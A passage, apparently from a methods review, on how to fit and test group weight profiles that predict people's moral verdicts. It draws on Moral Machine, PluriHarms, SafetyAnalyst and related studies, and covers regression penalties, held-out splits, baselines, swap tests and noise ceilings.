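When two categories usually rise and fall together, the data contain few cases that show which of them people are responding to. Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor:

VIF_k = 1 / (1 − R²_k)

R²_k is the share of the variation in category k's scores that the other categories can predict. If R²_k is 0.8, the factor is 5, and the margin of error on the weight is a little over twice as wide as it would be for an unrelated category. If R²_k is 0.95, the margin is about four and a half times as wide. A slightly different set of dilemmas could then produce quite different weights.

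Penalizing large weights reduces this instability. The regression then minimizes the misfit plus a penalty, which is λ Σ w_k² in ridge regression and λ Σ |w_k| in the lasso. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually choose it by repeatedly leaving out some of the fitting items and checking which λ gives the best predictions for them.

Suppose rule-following and law-abiding behavior always have identical scores. Only the sum of their weights then affects the predictions, so these three pairs fit equally well:

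| Weight on rule-following | Weight on law-abiding behavior | Ridge charge (λ = 1) | Lasso charge (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 34 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both penalties rule out the absurd first pair. Ridge regression then splits the weight evenly, while the lasso penalizes the other two pairs equally. Real scores are never quite identical, so the lasso tends to keep whichever category fits slightly better and set the other's weight to zero. A zero from the lasso is therefore weak evidence that a group doesn't care about that category.

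In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues combined the lasso with a rule that kept every variance inflation factor below 5. Besides the 39 value categories, they had scores for harmful actions and effects. The final regression kept 42 features and explained 27% of the variation in ratings. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on 42 numbers summarizing a language model's internal activity as it processed each request. Those explained 34%, so using categories that people can read reduced accuracy modestly.

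Even with these precautions, psychological harm had a negative coefficient, so other things equal, requests that scored higher on it got lower harm ratings. Li and colleagues take this to mean that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers. That may be right, but the coefficient only measures what psychological harm adds once the regression has accounted for related features such as self-harm, so it doesn't show that people regard psychological harm as harmless.

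Ordinary penalties also make groups harder to compare, because they pull weights towards zero, and more strongly for groups with less data. A small group could therefore seem to care less about everything. A better penalty for comparing groups is λ Σ (w_gk − w_k)², where w_gk is the group's weight on consideration k and w_k is the weight for the whole population. A group's weights then differ from the population's only where its verdicts provide good evidence of a difference.

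### Individual weights around a group mean

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to individuals, pulling each person's estimated weights towards their group's. It uses the Moral Machine's car dilemmas, and its model has four parts.

A list of 24 numbers, Θ, records how many of each type of character an outcome spares, along with facts such as how many pedestrians are crossing on red. A matrix A of zeros and ones, the same for everybody, converts the list into 18 abstract features, such as "old" or "female". An old woman adds one to both.

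**A linear utility.** The value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features:

u(Θ) = w · AΘ

**A logistic choice rule.** The chance that a player swerves depends on the difference in value between swerving (Θ₁) and staying on course (Θ₀):

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(Θ₁) − u(Θ₀)))

**Weights drawn around a group mean.** Player i's weights come from a normal distribution centered on the weights of their group, g:

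w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

The diagonal of the matrix Σ_g shows how much members differ in the weight they give each feature. Its other entries show which weights tend to rise or fall together. If players who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a player's choice about infants helps predict that player's later choice about a pregnant woman. Kim and colleagues estimate the individual weights, the group mean and Σ_g together, using a prior in which every group weight has a mean of zero.

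The first three parts closely match the group-weighted sum. The features AΘ take the place of relevance times valence, but they count the characters involved, and the researchers set them by hand.

The fourth part decides how far to trust a player's own choices. In a simplified version with one weight, the estimate is

ŵ_i = (τ² × own estimate + s² × group mean) / (τ² + s²)

where τ² is the variance between members and s² is the uncertainty in the player's own estimate. Say a player's eight choices suggest a weight of 2.0 with s² = 3, while the group mean is 0.8 and τ² = 1. The estimate is 1.1, much closer to the group. If more choices cut s² to 0.25, it moves up to 1.76.

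To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 players and kept the first 13 decisions of each. They fitted the weights to eight of a player's decisions and predicted the other five, using samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 players. The largest sample thus gave 1,024 decisions for fitting and 640 to predict. They compared the model with three simpler ones:

- one shared weight for each character and factor
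- one shared weight for each abstract feature
- separate weights for each player, with no group mean

The full model's accuracy kept improving as the sample grew, but the accuracy of the model with separate weights for each player didn't, because without a group mean it can't use one player's choices to predict another's. Kim and colleagues attribute the full model's advantage over separate weights to its group structure.

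Among 1,727 US players, decisions also took longer when the model gave both options a similar chance. This fits the idea that the weights capture something about how people decide, although close dilemmas may also have been more complicated to look at.

The test provides little evidence about differences between groups, however, because it treated all the players in a sample as one group. The group mean helped to predict the verdicts of people whose own choices were already in the data. Kim and colleagues did not compare how well a player's verdicts are predicted by the mean of the player's own country and by the mean of another. The model could support such a test, and they did estimate a mean for 99 Danish players, but only as an illustration.

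### SafetyAnalyst and whose labels it learned

SafetyAnalyst also has fitted weights. For each request, a language model lists who could be affected, what harmful or beneficial actions could follow, and what effects these could have. It labels each effect by likelihood, extent and whether it is immediate. Each effect's score is the product of the weights for its action, likelihood, extent and timing. The harm score is the sum of these scores, with benefits discounted and counted as negative. There are 28 weights in total.

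Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 requests, half labeled harmful and half benign, from a synthetic dataset called WildJailbreak. They then tested the system on 300 held-out requests using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged requests that really are harmful with the share of harmful requests that the system flags. The system scored 88.8 out of 100 when their own small model listed the effects and 91.8 when GPT-4o did. So 28 weights are enough to reproduce these labels quite accurately.

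Under the fitted weights, a benefit counted only 7.59% as much as a comparable harm, and defamation had the highest weight of any harmful action, ahead of child harm. The weights reflect whichever annotators or language models labeled WildJailbreak, according to Li and colleagues, so it would be a mistake to read them as a community's values. Li and colleagues suspect that the labels took too little account of the benefits of a helpful answer. They left fitting the weights to diverse human populations for future work.

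PluriHarms later took a step in that direction by fitting SafetyAnalyst to the ratings of its 100 US annotators. It did this separately for each annotator and also for the average of all 100 annotators, using 100 requests for fitting and 50 for testing each time. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, alongside results for GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

| Method | Using the person's own ratings | Using average ratings |
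|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst with fitted weights | 0.311 | 0.361 |
| GPT-4.1 with a written summary of values | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| GPT-4.1 with example ratings | 0.196 | 0.254 |

Personal weights cut SafetyAnalyst's error by about 14%. Some of that gain may come from matching how a person uses the scale, since someone who rates everything as fairly harmful would get higher weights overall. The fitted weights still did worse than GPT-4.1, which had an error of 0.263 with no information about the annotators, compared with 0.386 for random guessing. This suggests that the listed effects or the way the formula combines them are also at fault. SafetyAnalyst was also not tested on the labels of two different communities, since the annotators were either separate individuals or one pool.

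### One regression per person

Clearer Thinking, an organization that makes online tools to help people understand their own judgments, has fitted weights to moral verdicts more directly. In *Research Report*, Over and Greenberg began with 323 short scenarios and 38 moral principles. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rated how strongly each scenario violated each principle, and a person settled any sizable disagreement between them. Then 359 people in the United States each rated about 130 scenarios from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral).

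Over and Greenberg fitted a separate linear regression for each participant, allowing no negative weights. They repeatedly dropped any principle with a zero or negative weight and refitted the rest. They also cut the list from 38 principles to 15 by removing those that were vague, added little accuracy or mattered for few participants. The remaining 15, which they called "dimensions", include dishonesty, loyalty, impurity and harm to vulnerable people.

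The median participant's model explained 47% of the variation in ratings kept out of the fitting (an R² of 0.47). The mean was 38%, so the method worked considerably worse for some people. These are respectable results for 15 numbers per person. A model with the average participant's weights would also predict part of the variation, because almost everyone agrees that some scenarios are worse than others, so the 47% doesn't measure how much personal weights add. Choosing the dimensions partly by how well they predicted the same participants' ratings may also have raised the figure a little.

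More than half of the participants needed eight dimensions or fewer, and 14% had a weight of zero on dishonesty. Over and Greenberg point out that a zero doesn't mean indifference, because related dimensions may already account for someone's concern. Physical pain, for example, dropped off the list because it rarely improved a prediction once the other principles were in the model, though Americans presumably do care about people getting hurt.

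A group's profile could be the average of its members' weights. Over's *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* reports that conservatism had a correlation of 0.39 with the weight on Christian teaching and −0.31 with the weight on prejudice. These differences are modest, as politics accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the weight on Christian teaching.

### Weights that change with the item

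In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the past judgments of real communities, using votes on comments in 45 Reddit forums, with up to 100,000 pairs of comments per forum. The model scores each comment on 19 attributes and predicts which comment in a pair got more net votes. Ten of the attributes are Schwartz values, and the other nine are features of style, such as humor. On average, the model's accuracy was 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's in relative terms.

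PrefPalette computes new weights for every comment and averages them to get a forum's profile, though, so it doesn't test fixed group weights. The model also takes the comment's text as input, so its predictions don't depend only on the attributes. And Reddit users upvote good jokes and thorough answers as well as sound moral views. Still, the study shows that communities already produce enough judgments to fit a detailed model without a survey.

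### Targets instead of weights

Adams and colleagues tested Kaleido as a comparison for their own method, few-shot comparative regression, which also uses target levels instead of weights. A language model sees five similar examples with known scores, then rates all the possible responses to a question on each attribute. The system picks the response with the smallest distance from the target:

distance = √(Σ_k (t_k − s_k)²)

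Here t_k is the target level for attribute k and s_k is the response's score on it. A low target differs from a low weight, since someone with a weight of zero on authority doesn't mind whether a response respects authority, whereas someone with a target of zero prefers one that doesn't. Targets can also represent a preference for a moderate amount of an attribute, which a weighted sum can't do because a higher score on a positively weighted attribute always raises the total.

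On moral questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, the method picked the correct response 55% to 59% of the time, depending on the language model and settings. Guessing would be right about half the time at most. With a larger model, the method reached 68% on a second dataset, which covers qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. For the moral questions, Adams and colleagues built 117,649 targets by combining seven levels on each of six attributes. Many of those combinations may not describe anyone, and a real group's target would have to come from the responses its members prefer.

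## Designing the held-out test

However someone estimates a weight profile, testing it on held-out verdicts takes five steps:

1. Fix the scores. Choose the scorer, its prompt, the categories and the rules for turning survey answers into verdicts. Then score every item and save the results before looking at any verdicts.
2. Split the data into a fitting part and a held-out part.
3. Fit each group's weights on the fitting part alone, and choose the strength of any penalty there too.
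4. Predict the held-out verdicts, once.
5. Compare the accuracy with that of simpler predictions and with the noise ceiling, which is the best accuracy any model could reach given how much people disagree.

The first step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a tester notices that a group condemns kind lies more often than its profile predicts, and rewords the scorer's prompt until honesty gets higher relevance scores. The held-out verdicts have then influenced the scores, even though the regression never used them.

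If the scorer is a language model, it may also have read about the results during training, especially the much-publicized Moral Machine results. The tester can't undo that, but the scores are the same for every group, so this knowledge should help all the profiles about equally. That makes a comparison between profiles safer than a raw accuracy figure.

### What each split tests

**New people.** Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained language models to predict people's ratings from short written descriptions of their values. They set aside half of the raters for testing. They wrote each rater's description from some of that rater's answers and tried to predict the others. They repeated this with five random splits and measured the improvement over a model given no information about the rater. One of their datasets had about 10,000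 raters but only 77 questions, so the test questions also appeared in training. The researchers could therefore use it to show that descriptions work for new people, but not that they work for new questions.

Holding out people is a weak test of group weights. If half of a country's players supply the weights and the other half supply the test data, both halves will give nearly the same majority verdict on each dilemma, so a model could pass by memorizing the verdicts.

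A **new-items split** puts all the verdicts on an item, its paraphrases and its near-repeats on the same side. A claim about new dilemmas needs at least this split.

**New kinds of dilemma.** A tester could fit weights on questions about honesty and property, then predict verdicts on euthanasia. This is much harder, because a model that describes one kind of choice well can be nearly useless on a similar kind. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on over 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on new participants, a new cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships), a changed task and entirely new topics, including moral decisions. When they added a third option to a two-option gambling task, a specialist model from psychology had an error of 0.98, where guessing gives 1.10 and lower is better. Centaur's error was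 0.42.

The held-out test can use a different dataset from the one used to fit the weights. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues trained language models on Pew polls and tested them on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs (*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, 2025). The wording, sample and format all change at once, so success is strong evidence but failure is hard to interpret. For example, if weights from a country's Moral Machine players don't predict its survey answers, the reason may be that the players differ from the survey's respondents.

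Wu and Bodhwani add that testers can hold out later periods or unseen combinations of attributes. For example, weights for older people and for women may not combine into good weights for older women.

### Baselines a group profile must beat

| Baseline | Explanation that beating it rules out |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the fitting data | The group gives the same answer to most items |
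| Equal weights, recalibrated | The scores and the boundary between verdicts do all the work |
| One fitted profile for everyone | Unequal weights help, but the same ones suit every group |
| The group's name alone, given to a language model | General knowledge about the group already predicts its verdicts |
| Another group's profile (the swap test) | Any group's fitted weights would have done as well |

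The language-model baseline depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Suh and colleagues tried three ways of telling a model which group to answer for and measured the distance between predicted and actual answers on OpinionQA. Giving every answer the same probability yields a distance of 0.178. Llama-3-70B, an older open model, scored 0.138 when the prompt gave the group in question-and-answer form, but 0.209, worse than equal probabilities, when prompted to answer as a member of the group. A tester should try several wordings with a current model, choose the best one on the fitting items, and report its score. A current model may also reproduce published poll results from its training data, which would make this baseline harder to beat.

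Random groups are a useful extra control. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict which online comments each of 5,002 US annotators would call toxic. One version had an extra component for each demographic group, and another had the same components but assigned annotators to groups at random. For women, the model scored 62.25 out of 100 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. The difference was not statistically significant for any group they tested.

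This result shows why it matters to compare the real groups with random groups of the same size. If the random groups gain as much from separate weights, the gain doesn't come from membership in the real groups. The result doesn't show that group membership is uninformative when nothing else is known about a person, because the models had already learned from each annotator's own labels.

### The swap test on contested items

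Suppose two groups have given majority verdicts on 1,000 held-out yes-or-no items. They agree on 850, and any profile gets 85% of those right. The other 150 are contested, and each group's own profile gets 70% of them right.

| Profile used to predict a group | 850 agreed items | 150 contested items | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 85% | 70% | 82.75% |
| One shared by both groups | 85% | 50% | 79.75% |
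| The other group's | 85% | 30% | 76.75% |

The two groups disagree on every contested item, so a shared profile's single prediction is right for exactly one of them. Its accuracy therefore averages 50% across the two groups, whatever the weights are. If the other group's profile is right about its own group on 70% of contested items, it must be wrong about this group on those same items, which leaves it 30% accurate here.

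The group's own profile beats the shared one by 20 points on contested items, but these are only 15% of the total, so overall accuracy rises by 0.15 × 20 = 3 points, from 79.75% to 82.75%. Someone who saw only the overall figures might conclude that group weights hardly matter. If 5% of the items were contested, the same advantage would add one point.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the margin of error for items scored as right or wrong:

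margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 70% on 150 items, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 63% and 77%, well above 50%. On all 1,000 items, the 3-point gain has a margin of about 3.4 points if the tester treats the two accuracies as independent, so the gain could be chance. Miller recommends comparing the two models item by item instead. If both profiles make the same predictions on the agreed items and their errors on the contested ones are unrelated, the margin falls to about 1.7 points and the gain is unlikely to be chance.

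These margins also assume that the items are unrelated. If the 150 contested items were 30 stories with five variants each, and a profile got all five variants of a story right or all five wrong, there would be only 30 independent results. The margin on the 70% would then be about 16 points. In one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more items. A tester needs about 195 contested items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from 50%, and about 780 if the true accuracy is 55%. OpinionQA probably has only a few hundred moral verdicts, and any two groups will agree on many of them. With that dataset, a tester could detect a large difference between two groups' weights but would probably miss a small one.

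Three precautions make the swap test fairer.

- **Average over both groups.** A shared profile could get 80% of contested items right for one group and 20% for the other, and would look impressive if the tester reported only the first group. (Such a lopsided result may mean that the scores themselves favor one group, which researchers can check by collecting scores from several populations.)
- **Identify the contested items with separate respondents.** If both groups are split almost evenly on an item, chance can make their majorities differ. The tester can use half of the respondents to pick the contested items and the other half to supply the verdicts.
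- **Swap only the weights.** If one group is simply more permissive, the constant in its fitted formula will be higher, and swapping the whole formula would lower accuracy even if the weights were identical. The tester should refit the constant and the overall scale for the group being predicted. A shared profile should get the same treatment. It can then make different predictions for the two groups and may do better than 50%, so the tester has to measure that baseline instead of assuming it.

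### The flat maximum

Two groups can have quite different weights and still do about equally well with each other's profiles. Research on prediction explains why. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes five prediction problems for which Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, drew 10,000 sets of random weights, keeping only the correct sign for each variable. One problem was to predict the grades of 90 psychology students from ten measures, such as test scores. Predictions from random weights had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual grades. Equal weights reached 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 for weights fitted to some students and tested on others.

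Fitted weights sometimes beat equal ones. In another of the problems, the diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients, fitted weights reached 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. Dawes estimated that ordinary regression needs at least 15 to 20 observations per variable before its weights beat equal ones. For 39 categories of consideration, that would be roughly 600 to 800 items, and PluriHarms had 150. Penalties on large weights should lower the requirement, but probably not enough to make equal weights an easy baseline to beat.

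Dawes used a term from earlier research, "flat maximum", for this pattern, in which accuracy barely changes as the weights vary around the best set. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that equal weights usually lose little accuracy even when the correct weights are known. Equal weights also predict well on new data because they aren't fitted to the noise in the old data. Waller, in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* (2008), showed that with three or more variables, for any set of weights other than the best-fitting one, infinitely many other sets fit exactly as well.

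The result depends on how the considerations relate to each other. With two considerations, X and Y, one profile might count Y twice as much as X, giving the total X + 2Y, while another does the reverse, giving 2X + Y. Dawes notes that these totals have a correlation of 0.80 if X and Y are unrelated. The same calculation gives the other rows below. The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed around zero.

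| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two totals | Items on which the profiles give the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| −0.8 | 0.00 | 50% |

The choice of weights hardly matters when considerations usually point the same way, so a test made up of everyday actions will tend to make every profile look equally good. But two profiles that nearly agree on such a test can disagree on half of the items when considerations usually conflict, as honesty and a friend's well-being do in kind lies. Both Dawes and Wainer limit their claims to variables that aren't negatively related. A test of group weights therefore needs plenty of real dilemmas.

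### Evidence for the weights themselves

Because of the flat maximum, high accuracy doesn't confirm that a group has the weights in its profile. Two further checks can.

To check whether the profiles are stable, the tester divides the items at random into halves, fits a profile to each half, and repeats this many times. Suppose one group's weight on honesty is 0.6 to 0.8 times its weight on well-being in nearly every half, and another group's is 1.1 to 1.4 times. The difference between the groups is then larger than the uncertainty within them. If the ranges overlapped heavily, the tester could still use the profiles for prediction but shouldn't describe the groups as having different priorities.

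A person's weights can be quite unstable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied 404 people who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, making 60 choices in each of three to five sessions. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less a person's models agreed, though the trend was weak. Estimation error probably explains part of the disagreement, since each model had eight patient features and was fitted to only 60 choices.

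A strong penalty produces stable weights whatever a group thinks, so stability alone isn't enough. If the penalty pulls every group's weights almost all the way to the population's, the profiles will barely change from one half of the data to the other.

The other check is to write items on which two candidate profiles make opposite predictions. Vision researchers use this method to compare neural networks. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed creating images that two networks classify differently and asking people what they see, because networks often agree or nearly agree on ordinary images. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared how well six networks predicted people's judgments of how similar faces are. No network was significantly better than all the others on randomly chosen pairs of faces or on a systematically varied set of pairs.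 On pairs designed to make the networks disagree, one network was clearly the best, and it was the best again on a second set.

The same method could separate the two profiles from the speed-limit example, one based on rule-following and the other on the duty to follow traffic laws. The first profile predicts disapproval of someone who ignores a chess club's rule against talking, while the second contains no consideration against doing so. A tester would score many items like this, keep those on which the profiles' predictions clearly differ, and collect new verdicts on them from the group.

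Accuracy on such items is useful only for choosing between the profiles. It is a poor guide to how well either would do on ordinary dilemmas. The face study likewise uses its accuracy figures to compare models, not as an absolute benchmark.

### Three measures of accuracy

The swap test above counted how often a profile's prediction matched the group's most common answer. This suits a claim about verdicts, but it treats a 51% majority like a 99% one. Two other measures compare a whole set of predicted shares with the actual ones. If p(a) is the share of the group that gave answer a, and q(a) is the predicted share, then

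log loss = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

Jensen-Shannon distance = √(½ Σ p(a) log₂(p(a)/m(a)) + ½ Σ q(a) log₂(q(a)/m(a)))

where m(a) is the average of p(a) and q(a). Log loss heavily penalizes a prediction that gives a low probability to something people often say. Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0, when the two sets of shares are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common.

In the example below, 70% of a group calls an action acceptable, 20% says it depends, and 10% calls it unacceptable. Prediction C is adapted from an example by Wu and Bodhwani.

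| Prediction | Acceptable / depends / unacceptable | Matches the most common answer | Log loss | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% / 1.5% / 1.5% | Yes | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| B | 35% / 40% / 25% | No | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| C | 70% / 30% / 0% | Yes | Infinite | 0.24 |
| Perfect | 70% / 20% / 10% | Yes | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Among the three imperfect predictions, B has the best log loss even though it gets the most common answer wrong. C has the best Jensen-Shannon distance but the worst possible log loss, because it assigns zero probability to an answer that one person in ten gave. A gets the most common answer right but assigns almost no probability to the answers of the 30% who disagree with it.

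Matches on contested items should be the main result because they directly measure whether a profile gives a group's verdicts. Log loss is a good second measure because it exposes overconfident profiles. Jensen-Shannon distance is most useful for questions with several answers. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state the logarithm's base and whether they took the square root. These choices make a large difference. With natural logarithms and no square root, C's 0.24 becomes 0.04.

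None of these measures accounts for the order of the answers. If most people say "somewhat likely", a prediction of "very likely" is closer than one of "very unlikely". Suh and colleagues therefore used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted shares would have to move along the scale to match the real ones.

### Estimating the noise ceiling

If people split 55% to 45% on a dilemma, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can get at most 55% of their choices right. Across three equally common dilemmas with majorities of 90%, 70% and 55%, the maximum is the average, about 72%. A group profile that correctly predicts 68% of individual choices would then be close to the maximum.

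Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, estimate the ceiling with a method they call table lookup. For yes-or-no verdicts it works as follows:

1. Divide the responses at random into ten parts.
2. Use nine parts to find the most common answer to each item.
3. Count how often that answer is correct in the tenth part.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

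The third step requires separate responses. Suppose a population is evenly split on every item, so the true ceiling is 50%, and five people answer each one. By chance alone, the larger side will average 69% of the five. A tester who used that average as the ceiling would set it 19 points too high.

Table lookup has the opposite problem when responses are scarce, since the most common answer in a small sample is often the wrong one for the population. It needs many responses per item, which the Moral Machine's age dilemmas have and most of its number dilemmas lack. (Researchers have measured a ceiling for car dilemmas.)

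With a ceiling in hand, Fudenberg and colleagues define a model's completeness as the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

If guessing gives 50% accuracy, a profile gives 65% and the ceiling is 75%, the profile is 60% complete. In the measure's original applications, a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, while the best model of how people imitate random sequences was 24% complete. Completeness depends on which items the tester includes, so a figure for car dilemmas wouldn't carry over to survey questions.

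The right ceiling also depends on what the profile predicts. For a group's majority verdict, the tester can split the respondents in half and see how often the two majorities agree. For the share of respondents giving each answer, Suh and colleagues resampled OpinionQA's respondents and compared the new shares with the originals. The average distance was 0.031, so a prediction that close is about as good as another sample of people. Their best fine-tuned model had a distance of 0.094, which closed 57% of the gap between assigning every answer equal probability and matching the resampled result.

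A person's own consistency limits how accurately a model can predict their verdicts. Keswani and colleagues repeated six of their kidney choices twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. A model that always gave each person's usual answer would therefore get about 80% to 94% of these choices right. Contested dilemmas also tend to involve trade-offs, so the limit for them is probably towards the lower end of that range.

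Any set of scores also has a lower ceiling of its own. If two dilemmas have identical scores but a group approves of one and condemns the other, no weights can predict both verdicts. Scores are rarely identical, so table lookup won't work on them. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest methods that assume similar inputs lead to similar outcomes. In practice, a tester could train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on the same scores. If it predicts the group's verdicts much better than the weighted sum does, the problem is how the weighted sum combines the scores. If the flexible model also falls well short of the ceiling from table lookup, the scores probably leave out something that people respond to.

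## What weighted features predict in the Moral Machine data

Agrawal and colleagues used 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions, in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, to test how well weighted sums predict choices in held-out dilemmas. The models' inputs are visible facts, such as who is crossing and whether the signal allows it, so they contain no scoring errors. The results therefore show how well weighted sums can predict people's choices when the inputs are exact.

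### How well a weighted sum does

The basic additive model gives each side of the road a value:

v(side) = Σ_i u_i l_i + Σ_m λ_m f_m

Here l_i is the number of characters of type i on that side and u_i is the value of one such character. The term f_m is 1 if rule m applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and λ_m is the rule's strength. One rule lowers a side's value if the car must swerve to save it, and the other lowers it if the side's pedestrians are crossing illegally. The 20 character types and two rules give the model 22 weights. The difference between the two sides' values goes into the same logistic formula as before.

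Agrawal and colleagues fitted each model to about 80% of the distinct dilemmas and tested it on the rest, using five different splits. The test dilemmas were therefore new to the model, but the fitting data could include close variants, such as the same dilemma with an extra dog.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two rules alone | 63.0% |
| Character values alone | 71.9% |
| Character values and the two rules | 75.6% |
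| The same, plus six contrasts between the groups, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| The same, plus finer contrasts and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Ceiling | 80.4% |

If guessing gives 50%, the 22 weights achieve 84% of the possible improvement (25.6 of 30.4 points). The true figure is probably higher, because Agrawal and colleagues inflated the ceiling by calculating it from the same decisions they used to find each dilemma's majority.

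*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the study, shows how much the weights matter. It used 12.5 million decisions, and its model that valued all characters equally was right 57.1% of the time. Separate values for humans and animals raised this to 63.0%, and a separate value for each type of character raised it to 73.2%. Equal weights did about as well as fitted ones in Dawes's prediction problems, but here they do 16 percentage points worse. Many car dilemmas have the same number of characters on both sides, so equal weights often produce a tie.

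### Where adding goes wrong

Adding contrasts and interactions raises the additive model's accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, but without them the model makes large errors on particular kinds of dilemma. In one example from the earlier version, a car must either hit a pregnant woman crossing illegally or swerve and kill a cat crossing legally. The additive model predicted that 41.1% of players would save the woman, but 77.9% did. The neural network predicted 79.7%.

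The model subtracted one penalty for the woman's illegal crossing and another for the swerve, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a pregnant woman and a cat. Each penalty has the same weight in every dilemma, but players give it more weight in some dilemmas than in others. They may use the crossing signal to choose between two similar adults, but hardly anyone uses it to choose between a woman and a cat, so a single weight has to be a compromise between the two cases.

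The same thing happened with age. When an old man was crossing legally and a boy illegally, with the car heading for the boy, the model predicted that 64.7% of players would save the old man, but only 35.0% did.

Agrawal and colleagues found such errors by comparing the additive model with the neural network rather than the raw data, because the largest gaps from the raw data were often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 players appeared to have killed four humans to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas the share was between 11.3% and 25.5%. Anyone testing a group's weights should check a surprising item against similar ones before concluding that the weights are wrong.

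Fixing the largest errors revealed subtler ones. Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people online to test three of these in preregistered experiments.

One of the model's errors was to overestimate how often players would save a criminal instead of an animal. This happened after the researchers added a bonus for humans over animals, and they had to exclude criminals from the bonus. The error is evidence against adding, because the model already had a separate value for criminals, fitted across all the dilemmas. In the experiment, participants choosing between a dog and a human saved criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than homeless men, old men or ordinary men. An additive model could fit that result alone by giving criminals a low value.

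The experiment on children is a cleaner test. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an ordinary adult added to each side. If c, o and a are the values of the child, the old person and the adult, then

(c + a) − (o + a) = c − o

The adult cancels out, so an additive model predicts the same choices in both versions. Participants chose similarly when the child was crossing legally or there was no signal. When the child was crossing illegally, they penalized the child's side more for it if an adult was there too. The researchers had predicted a difference in four comparisons, and three of those differences were statistically significant. So was one of the eight where they had predicted no difference. Their explanation is that people excuse a child who may not understand the rule, but don't excuse an adult.

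In the third experiment, it was unclear who was breaking the law. When there is a signal, one side is crossing legally and the other illegally. Without a signal, neither side gets the penalty for crossing illegally, so an additive model puts a person's chance of being saved roughly halfway between the chances with and without the right of way. Participants' choices fit this pattern when the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, whom they already preferred to save. When it was heading for a man or a large person, they treated that person almost as if they were crossing illegally. All eight of the researchers' predictions held.

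### Exceptions in a sum of considerations

A weighted sum of considerations can go wrong in the same way, since each term adds the same amount whatever the other terms are. Its one advantage over the car models is that the scorer rates relevance and valence afresh for every action. If the scorer gives the duty to obey traffic laws a relevance of 0.9 when an adult crosses illegally but 0.3 when a young child does, the sum can reproduce the excuse for children.

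But the exception is now part of the scores, so it applies to every group. A society that doesn't excuse the child has the same problem as the group that sees no dishonesty in a kind lie. The society's weights can represent how much it cares about a rule, but not who it thinks the rule should apply to.

Contrasts, such as the bonus for humans over animals, depend on who is on both sides of the road, so a scorer given a description of only one side can't account for them. This is a good reason to state in each description who dies and who is spared.

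A tester could add interaction terms to the sum, but there are too many to estimate from a typical dataset. The 39 categories in PluriHarms form 741 pairs and 9,139 triples, and that study had 150 items. Even with millions of decisions, an automatic search through two- and three-way interactions did only a little better than the original additive model. The neural network needed roughly 100,000 decisions before it beat the additive models. A country with 100 players has about 1,300 decisions, which are too few to find the interactions from its data alone. The practical solution is to estimate the interactions from everybody's choices and let only the main weights differ between groups, which assumes that the groups share the same interactions.

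### Weights fitted by country

Agrawal and colleagues fitted all these models to everyone's choices together, so their 75.6% is a result for one of the baselines, a single fitted profile for everyone. We can't tell from it whether Japanese players' weights predict Japanese choices better than Mexican players' weights do. In principle, separate weights for each country could beat the 80.4% ceiling, which applies only to models that make the same prediction for everybody.

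Other researchers have fitted weights to smaller units, but for different purposes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2017) describes a separate linear model for each of 1.3 million players, based on 18.3 million choices and 23 features. The researchers averaged all the players' weights into one profile and reported an accuracy of 98.2% for choices between two options. This accuracy is how often the averaged profile picked the same option as a simulated vote among the individual models. It was not measured against real people's held-out choices.

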